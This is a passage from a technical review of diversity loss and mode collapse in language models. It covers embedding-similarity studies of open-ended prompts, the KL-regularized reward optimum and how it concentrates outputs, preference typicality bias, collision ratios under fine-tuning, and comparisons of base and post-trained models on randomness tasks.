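The formatting rule, which banned titles and colons, made almost no difference to originality, but the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points compared with the plain request. This is why the two need to be measured separately. Under the rule, the models produced more than 100 exact duplicates of common suggestions, such as building a miniature greenhouse. Some of the fall in uniqueness may be due to wording, because two ideas are more likely to match exactly when neither has a title.

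Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples for measuring the spread of a model's outputs and the chance of an exceptional one, which they define as the top 1%. Fifty is probably enough to measure the spread but not the chance of an exceptional output, because a response that occurs once in 100 runs is more likely than not to be missing from 50.

### Similarity within and between language models

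Haase and colleagues studied one task, whereas Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied 100 prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-4o to pick out about 26,000 prompts that could have several good answers, such as requests for a joke about electric vehicles or a tip for managing a team, and selected the 100 from these. To check that the larger set was open-ended, they had three people judge each prompt in a separate sample of 100 from it. A majority agreed that the prompt was open-ended in 89 cases.

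Jiang and colleagues had each model answer each prompt 50 times, then measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. They set the temperature to 1 but also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This removes some rare outputs, so the results describe the models with that setting rather than their full distributions.

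They concentrated on 25 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, and in 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Across their full list of more than 70 models, the figure was 70%, ranging from 20% for Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to 92% for Qwen-Max, a large one. Small models aren't necessarily more creative, since incoherent text can also have low embedding similarity.

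Rewording the prompts made little difference. In a separate test with 42 models, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to a prompt and its paraphrases. Haase and colleagues also found that minor rewordings have little effect.

Jiang and colleagues found that different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, answers by DeepSeek-V3 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, close to the 0.86 between DeepSeek-V3's own answers. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, some models gave identical answers.

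The best-known result is a chart of answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues took 50 answers from each of the 25 models and used principal component analysis to plot the answers' embeddings on two axes. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The chart is essentially an expressive range chart that uses embeddings instead of hand-made metrics.

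### How many kinds of metaphor?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested that description on two sets of answers. They collected the first by asking 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times each. For the second, Jiang and colleagues shared the answers about time from 43 of their models. These are not the same 25 models as in the chart, so the test is not quite a direct check.

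The two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance in the new answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and 18% to 19% for the 43 older models. Answers that overlap on the chart can therefore be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out, as game levels can.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for clusters using many more dimensions. They used three methods, which define a cluster differently. A mixture model treats the data as a sum of simple rounded clouds and chooses the number of clouds that best balances accuracy against complexity. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. The spectral method links each answer to its most similar neighbours and looks for groups with few links between them. The table gives the number of clusters for time:

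| Method | 15 newer models (750 answers) | 43 older models (2,150 answers) | Samples of 15 older models (750 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

The results for the two full sets are all above two, but they range from 4 to 42, so "many clusters" depends on the method nearly as much as "two clusters" did. Some coarser settings gave exactly two clusters for the older models. The last column is also awkward for Schaeffer and colleagues. It matches their own set in number of models and answers, and there two of the three methods find only one to three clusters. They attribute this to neighbouring groups merging, not to the answers containing only two ideas. That may be right, but the cluster counts alone can't establish it.

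Reading the answers is a better test, because the original claim was about what the metaphors say. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record everything that each answer compared time to:

| | 15 newer models | 43 older models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Next most common comparison | Sculptor (18.4%) | Thief (4.5%) |
| Answers that mention weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
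| Number of different comparisons | 37 | 144 |

(An answer can contain several comparisons, so the percentages for the newer models add up to more than 100.)

These labels are fairly trustworthy for the main finding. A second language model, which saw only the text, checked whether answers contained a river. It agreed with the labels on all 100 of the newer answers it checked and 98 of 100 older ones. The two models could make the same mistakes, but spotting a river is easy.

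The labels show one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which contradicts the description of two clusters. Weaving was not even the second most common comparison in either set.

The models look no more varied after this correction. Among the 617 newer answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which is less variety than two equally common metaphors would give. Two of these answers drawn at random would both use a river about 72% of the time (0.851² ≈ 0.72).

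Most of the tail comes from a few models that answer with lists. Of the 750 newer answers, 132 offered a list of several metaphors, and all of these came from 5 of the 15 models. When Schaeffer and colleagues included the lists, the effective number rose from 1.86 to 6.23. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in lists. In the older set, one model that answered with brainstormed lists supplied more than a third of all the comparisons. A user who wants one metaphor from a typical model is therefore much less likely to see the tail than the table suggests.

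Pooling the models' outputs also hides how varied each model is. Suppose 12 of 15 models always chose a river, while one always chose a thief, one a candle and one a train. The pool would be 80% rivers with a small tail, yet every model would have collapsed completely. The pool would look the same if each model chose a river 80% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other three. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own tail.

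Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. Of the 12 topics, which included love, food and the internet, it had the most similar answers within each model and the third most similar across the whole pool. When a model separately labelled the answers on all 12 topics, the most common idea made up about 48% of those it could classify, which is still repetitive but well below the 80% or 90% for rivers.

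### A stricter baseline for similarity

As with any measure of diversity, judging whether a similarity of 0.8 is high requires a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Competent writers' answers to the same prompt would also be more similar than that. For example, two people's 100-word descriptions of the Roman Empire will be more similar than a description of the Roman Empire and a birthday message.

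Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each and assigned every answer one core idea. For 50 prompts, they clustered the embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. Clustering has the weakness that it relies on the same embeddings as the similarity scores, but the two approaches gave similar medians:

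| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from the answers responding to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, so a score that high does not show that two answers contain the same idea.

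Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the share for different-idea pairs identified by clustering, and 3.1 times the share for those identified by labels. So same-prompt pairs still exceed 0.8 more often than the stricter baseline, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

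A rough calculation can estimate how often two answers to the same prompt share an idea. Suppose different-idea pairs exceed 0.8 in 20% of cases, and same-idea pairs always do. If x is the share of pairs with the same idea, then x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.612, so x is about 0.52. Using 32% instead of 20% gives 0.43. Some same-idea pairs surely fall below 0.8, so x has to be higher than these estimates. This suggests that two answers share an idea about half the time or more. The estimate is only a guide, because the figures come from different models, prompts and sampling settings, and pairs from one model may also share a style.

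Newer models still seem to have the problem. Similarity between outputs from the same model averaged 0.805 across Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models, close to what Jiang and colleagues found. The prompts were different, so the comparison is not exact.

### The missing comparison with people

The stricter baseline separates repeated ideas from the effects of a shared prompt, but it doesn't show that models repeat ideas more than people do. People sometimes have the same idea too, so they would also exceed a baseline made up only of pairs with different ideas.

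Neither group of researchers measured how varied human answers to these prompts are. This matters especially for the river metaphor, which goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 90% of people also compared time to a river, the models would be reproducing human habits and would not show mode collapse relative to human writers. In Skobelev and colleagues' programming test, human solutions were less varied than those of some models, so human answers to these prompts may not be more varied than the models' answers.

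Schaeffer and colleagues asked online workers to answer three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use them as a human baseline. Future studies will need a way to verify that people wrote the answers.

The evidence on similarity between models also lacks a human baseline. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 from all 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model's answers were unlike every other model's, the count would be one. If all the models drew from the same distribution, 50 random answers would come from about 22 models. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

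The count also does not distinguish a model repeating itself from different models giving similar answers. If one model gave exactly the same answer 50 times, those 50 would be the most similar set and the count would be one, even if the other 24 models gave almost the same answer. A low count therefore does not prove that the models differ from one another. The average similarities between models are easier to interpret, though they still need a human baseline.

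Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after the reanalysis. The chart's caption now describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", and they now say that the similarity between answers to different prompts is "not a matched baseline". They also softened their conclusion that the remedy has to come from changes to training. The main measurements did not change, and the abstract still reports a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect". In the limitations section, they still call the split between rivers and weavers a clear pattern, although only 3.3% of the answers they shared mention weaving.

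## How fine-tuning can narrow or widen a distribution

Post-training can make a model's answers more repetitive even when it works as designed, because the best-scoring distribution may itself be narrow. For reward training, a short formula gives that distribution, so researchers can work out how varied a perfectly trained model's answers would be and check how close real training comes to it.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

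RLHF and RLVR usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of output y under the model in training, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model and R(y) its reward. The quantity to maximise is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives:

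J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

The weights π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Then J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π. The KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the optimum is π*. Skobelev and colleagues note that DPO has the same optimum under its assumptions about preferences.

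Suppose the reference model answers the weekend prompt with a walk 50% of the time, baking bread 30% and a museum 20%. The reward is 1.0 for the walk and 0.9 for the other two. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.5e¹⁰, 0.3e⁹ and 0.2e⁹. Dividing them by e⁹ gives about 1.36, 0.3 and 0.2, so the walk's probability is 1.36/1.86 ≈ 0.73.

| | Walk | Bread | Museum | Effective number (from collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
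| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Optimum, β = 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.01 |

With a weak penalty, the walk displaces two answers that are almost as good. Selecting for straight paths similarly narrowed the range of Launchpad's levels.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings specify a concentrated optimum, so a model can collapse because training succeeded. They compare two outputs at a time, which removes Z:

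π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

At β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same for any β. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Suppose a model solves a problem by three correct methods with probabilities 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and is wrong the other 90% of the time. Training that eliminates the wrong answers raises these probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each method is ten times as likely as before, so the rarest is still only 40% as likely as the most common.

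Equal rewards for correct answers preserve any bias the reference model had among them, without adding to it. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a diversity failure too, because they want every high-reward output to end up with a high probability. That is a demanding standard, since the correct answers remain as varied as they were in the reference model.

When a rarer output has a higher reward than a common one, the penalty strength β determines which is more likely at the optimum. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the common output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132. The common output is more likely when β is above this value, and the rarer one is more likely when β is below it.

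### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that the penalty "prevents mode collapse". An exponential is never zero, so every output with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum.

Both arguments are mathematically correct. At β = 0.02, the model suggests a walk 99% of the time, but the bread and the museum still have non-zero probabilities, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* requires. The disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The penalty prevents outputs from becoming impossible, but it prevents them from repeating more often than those of a reference distribution only when β is large enough relative to the differences in reward.

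The guarantee of non-zero probability also adds little for language models, because their last step, softmax, gives every token a positive probability (apart from rounding) with or without a KL penalty. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is possible in theory, but no user will ever see it.

Some researchers have hoped to preserve variety by reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π), which grows very large if the model neglects something the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this version has a different optimum:

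π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the weekend example, the walk's probability is 0.71 at β = 0.1 and 0.91 at β = 0.02, so reversing the penalty slows the concentration but doesn't stop it. The two penalties differ more in the tail. At β = 0.001, bread and the museum have a combined probability of about 0.005 under the reversed penalty and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ under the usual one.

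### What happens during training

A real training run may not reach its optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and anything else earned 0. They repeated this with several penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model had favoured.

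The formula for the optimum does not predict this. If 60% of the original model's valid answers were 1s, 60% would still be 1s at the optimum. Unless the original model was already extremely lopsided, these runs produced a narrower distribution than the one that optimizes their objective.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse an idealised model that picks one of several outcomes and learns by small steps that raise its average reward, with no penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then:

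rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose the model gives 1 with probability 0.3, 2 with probability 0.2 and a badly formatted answer with probability 0.5. Either number earns a reward of 1 and a badly formatted answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and each number has an advantage of 0.5. Probability times advantage is 0.15 for 1 but only 0.10 for 2, so 1 becomes even more likely relative to 2, although both earn the same reward. The effect weakens as badly formatted answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

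With a KL penalty, the training objective has a single optimum that keeps the original proportions, so long and accurate enough training would bring the model back to them. Sinha and colleagues are too pessimistic about this objective when they conclude that maximising average reward makes collapse unavoidable and that the penalty merely opposes it. But when β is 0.001, the penalty pulls the model back very weakly, and real runs use small random batches that can also tip a model towards one answer. In another of their tests, on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a model trained with a standard algorithm called GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for unpredictability.

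Reward training can also widen a distribution if rare outputs earn higher rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving every sufficiently good output the reward of the most common good one, plus a bonus of β · ln(π_ref(most common)/π_ref(y)). With β = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.05 for bread and 0.09 for the museum. At the optimum, each of the three suggestions then has a probability of one third, and the effective number rises from the reference model's 2.6 to 3.

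In the test with 1s and 2s, many runs with this bonus learned to give both numbers about equally often. Results on open-ended chat prompts were mixed. The original model averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.88 for an ordinary reward-trained version and 4.62 for the best version with the bonus, with standard errors of about 0.25. By an embedding-based measure, however, the version with the bonus was no more varied than the ordinary ones, and all the trained versions were less varied than the original model. *SAGE* (2026) changes the reference distribution instead of the reward, and reports that models solved more math problems both in one attempt and within several.

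### Typical answers and small majorities

Exact ties in reward are rare when the rewards come from people's preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompting remedy, argue that people tend to prefer familiar text and that this preference breaks ties in favour of the commonest answer. They call it typicality bias, and they model the reward as:

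R(y) = R_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y) + noise

R_true is how good the answer really is, and α measures how strongly people favour text that a base model finds likely. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(R_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, so the answers no longer keep their original proportions. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

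To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability was also rated more helpful. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful, and they estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another (both ± 0.07).

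This is good evidence that raters prefer likelier text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both likelier and more helpful. The estimates of α also cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the scale of HelpSteer's ratings, while the formula requires the log-probability of the whole answer and the scale of the reward in training.

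Narrowing can happen even if raters have no bias towards typical text. Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the share of people who prefer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). If 60% prefer A, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. At the optimum, A is then 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as B:

| Share of people who prefer A | Share of outputs that are A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
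|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

The outputs match the split in opinion only when β = 1. At β = 0.1, the model would almost never output B, even though 40% of people prefer it. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, Xiao and others showed in 2024 that RLHF tends to amplify majority-style answers in this way. Adding more raters would not help, because the reward model in this example is already perfectly accurate.

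### Which answer a model settles on

The formula suggests that a model will collapse onto answers its reference model already favoured, unless the rewards differ enough to override that preference. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied which answers models collapse onto in practice. They used 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, and two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, whose developers had released the versions from each stage of training. For each task they began the model's answer in 100 ways, from "The number is" to "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

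The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. When the task was to pick a random digit, one opening led mostly to 7s and another to 1s. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave nearly the same distribution whatever the opening, and it closely resembled one of the 100 distributions that the base model had produced. Samanta and colleagues call that distribution the seed. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers further on the seed's most common options. The share of answers on those options ended up about 1.4 times as high as in the base model for OLMo 2 and 1.3 times for Tulu 3.

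Supervised fine-tuning and the later stages therefore removed different kinds of variety. Supervised fine-tuning made the distributions for different openings alike, but that alone does not make any of them narrow. For example, if half the openings had always led to 7 and half to 1, and fine-tuning had produced an even mix of both after every opening, the outputs for each opening would have become more varied. The later stages concentrated probability within each distribution, mostly on options that were already common, as expected from the formula when rewards are similar.

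Samanta and colleagues identified the seed afterwards by searching the base model's 100 distributions for the closest match, so the search itself partly explains the match. More convincingly, a seed from one family's base model also predicted which options the other family would come to favour. This suggests that these preferences come from patterns common to large collections of text rather than from one company's training methods. The effect was less clear for numbers from 1 to 500, where later training did not concentrate answers on the seed's common options.

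### Training on human answers

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to maximise. It raises the probability of the example answers, so a model that learned perfectly would be exactly as varied as its examples. Skobelev and colleagues examined what happens when learning is imperfect. Their main measure is the collision ratio:

R = C(q) / C(p)

The ratio R = C(q)/C(p) compares the model's collision probability, C(q), with C(p), the collision probability of a target such as human answers to the same prompt. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. At R = 2, the model has half the target's effective number of answers.

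They asked whether training on too few examples pushes this ratio in a particular direction. Imagine fine-tuning the same model many times on different samples of the same size. Let p be the target's probabilities for the next token after a given text, q a fitted model's probabilities, and b the difference between the average of q over all the runs and p. Then:

average R = 1 + (variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p·b) / C(p)

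The variance and Σ b² can only raise the ratio. Suppose the target is a fair coin, with collision probability C(p) = 0.5, and half the runs assign heads a probability of 0.7 while the other half assign it 0.3. The average is right, so b is zero, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58, which makes the ratio 0.58/0.5 = 1.16.

The last term can be negative and can outweigh the others. If the target is 0.9 and 0.1 but every run gives 0.5 and 0.5, then b is −0.4 and 0.4. Σ b² is 0.32, the last term is −0.64 and C(p) is 0.82, so R = 1 − 0.32/0.82 ≈ 0.61. A model that has not yet learned what people prefer is too varied. Fitting a small sample can therefore make a model's output either too narrow or too varied.

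Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong the model's diversity can be:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats collision as an average over pairs of outputs. Two distributions over pairs can give very different averages only if the distributions themselves differ, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that difference in terms of the KL divergence. KL(p‖q) is also the part of the training loss that better learning can remove. As this part approaches zero, the model's diversity must approach the target's.

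The two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence, which is 0.1 for a short answer with a divergence of 0.01. This limit is useless for most long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. A 500-token answer with an average of 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 5, so the limit is more than 2, but probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the limit gives no useful figure for their programming experiment.

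Their first experiment used two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights and were over-dispersed at the smallest sample sizes and slightly to moderately collapsed at most others. In the other, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. These models' average ratio was about 4.5 with 500 training sequences and fell as the sample grew. Both faults therefore occurred, although the two set-ups differed in vocabulary and model size as well as starting point.

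The other experiments used human data and four small models that had already been through post-training. For three opinion surveys, the prompt described a person's age, sex, education and so on, and asked a survey question. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the listed options with how often two real respondents from that group gave the same answer. The last experiment was the programming test, whose human solutions came from a collection called CodeNet. The table gives median ratios before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all the data:

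| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.035 → 0.971 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.637 → 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.740 → 0.915 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.844 → 1.003 |

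Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had between about a third and two thirds of the human effective number of answers on the surveys. Fine-tuning on a little data could move a model further from the human level. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5 2B's effective number almost exactly matched the human one at first, rose to 2.22 times it with a small training set, and then moved back toward it with more data. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey, at least when the researchers used the version of each model with the lowest recorded validation loss.

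A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers, because swapping the shares of two answers leaves the collision probability unchanged. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. Its median was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterwards, so the models learned which respondents give which answers. The ratios also stayed close to 1 (between 1.03 and 1.08) for respondents whose answers were not used in training or validation.

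The evidence of over-dispersion in programming is weaker. Before fine-tuning, only 43% of the smaller Qwen model's outputs and 14% of the larger one's were valid Python, and the comparison left out the rest. The human programs were all correct solutions, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

### Different training targets

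These results do not contradict the argument that preference training narrows outputs, because the two kinds of training have different targets. Skobelev and colleagues split the gap between a preference-trained model and people into two parts:

average C(model) − C(people) = [average C(model) − C(π*)] + [C(π*) − C(people)]

More data and better training can shrink the first bracket but not the second, which is the gap between the optimum and people. If people's weekend suggestions had the same 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 split as the reference model, their collision probability, C(people), would be 0.38. The optimum at β = 0.1 has a collision probability of 0.57, so a perfectly trained model would have a ratio of 1.5. At β = 0.02 the ratio would be 2.6. The ratio could also be below 1 if the rewards favoured rare suggestions, and Skobelev and colleagues do not claim that the optimum is always narrower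 than human answers.

Supervised fine-tuning brought variety closer to the human level in the surveys but made the answers to different openings nearly identical in Samanta and colleagues' random-choice tasks. Different targets may also explain this difference. The survey data contained many people's conflicting answers to the same question. Ordinary post-training uses a collection of good answers, which need not show how often people would give each one. If 7 is the answer in most of the examples where the prompt requests a random digit, a model that imitates them well will also mostly answer 7.

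## What studies of post-trained language models found

In theory, post-training can narrow the range of a model's outputs, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rewards, the examples and the starting point. To see what happens in practice, researchers sample from checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training. Companies rarely release checkpoints of their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are smaller and older than the best systems now in use.

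### RLHF on summaries

Kirk and colleagues made an early controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between pairs of summaries, and used it to train a copy of the SFT model further with RLHF. Differences between the two models therefore come from RLHF.

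GPT-4, standing in for human raters, scored the RLHF model above the SFT model on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not part of the fine-tuning. But the RLHF model's 16 summaries of any one post were much less varied than the SFT model's, as measured by wording and by embedding distance. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a measure of variety in logical content. Five sizes of another base model, OPT, gave similar results.

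Across posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RLHF moves a model's outputs towards one style whatever the prompt. To test whether the reward model alone was responsible, they generated 16 summaries of each post with the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across posts, these selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's ordinary ones. The reward model's scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of variety, although picking the best of 16 may change the outputs less than RLHF does.

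When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty to hold the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model, the summaries became worse and less varied. According to the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, a stronger penalty should increase variety. The formula describes a fully trained model, so one possible explanation is that these models stopped well short of the optimum.

Kirk and colleagues also compared SFT and RLHF models that follow general instructions, and found no meaningful difference in diversity. This is weak evidence that RLHF preserves variety on such tasks. They describe the experiments as initial and suspect that their measures, which suit single sentences, work poorly on long answers. The RLHF model's answers also tended to be longer, which distorts most of the measures. Since the study starts from SFT models, it can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning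 had already removed.

### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three versions came from the open Tulu project: one trained with SFT only, one with SFT and DPO, and one with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

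In one task, models had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The correct distribution is uniform, so no human baseline was needed. Each model gave 1,500 valid answers. The base models somewhat favoured 7, but the post-trained models favoured it far more, and Llama-Instruct picked it most of the time. Measured by Pearson's χ² divergence, the post-trained models' answers were about ten times as far from uniform as the base models' answers, or further.

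When the task was to write ten random numbers in a row, every post-trained model most often produced a sequence with no repeats. In a truly random sequence of ten drawn from the same 11 numbers, the chance of no repeats is 11!/11¹⁰, or about one in 650. The most common result is three repeats, as it was for the base models. Avoiding repeats made the post-trained models seem better than the base models, because it spread their choices more evenly. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions used the 11 numbers more evenly than the base model did. A chart of how often each number occurred would not have shown the lack of repeats.

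West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and a hiding game against a program that could see their probabilities. In the hiding game, the program always searched the model's likeliest hiding place, so the share of rounds in which it found the model is about equal to the average probability of the model's favourite choice. The results for the 70-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Rock paper scissors (% won minus % lost) | Hiding game (% of rounds found) |
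|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 14.3 |
| Base | −15.0 | 24.5 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 46.9 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | 65.1 |
| Tulu, all stages | −33.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | 69.0 |

In the hiding game, supervised fine-tuning and DPO each made the Tulu model much more predictable, and reinforcement learning added little. In rock paper scissors, most of the Tulu models' loss came with DPO.

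The evidence on poetry is more limited. People compared four-line poems by the base model, the full Tulu model and Llama-Instruct, which each wrote five poems on each of four topics. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem ranked most original but never the one ranked most pleasant. Preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on people's preferences could plausibly make poems more pleasant without making them more original. But the comparisons don't measure how varied each model's poems were, because they picked the best single poem, and a model that always writes the same poem can still write an original one.

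### The branching factor

Most texts have no correct distribution to compare with, but a model's own probabilities show how many ways it might continue a text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express this as a branching factor, the effective number of choices for each token:

B = exp(H/N)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always had three equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 3.

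One study sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks including exam questions, news articles and stories. The branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, was typically two to five times as high in the base models as in the post-trained ones. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 in the base model to 1.2 after post-training.

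A twofold difference in branching factor compounds with each token. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 3 gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion effective texts, while a factor of 1.5 gives about 3,300. These are counts of wordings, and a billion wordings may all express one idea, so the branching factor doesn't measure how much variety of meaning post-training removed.

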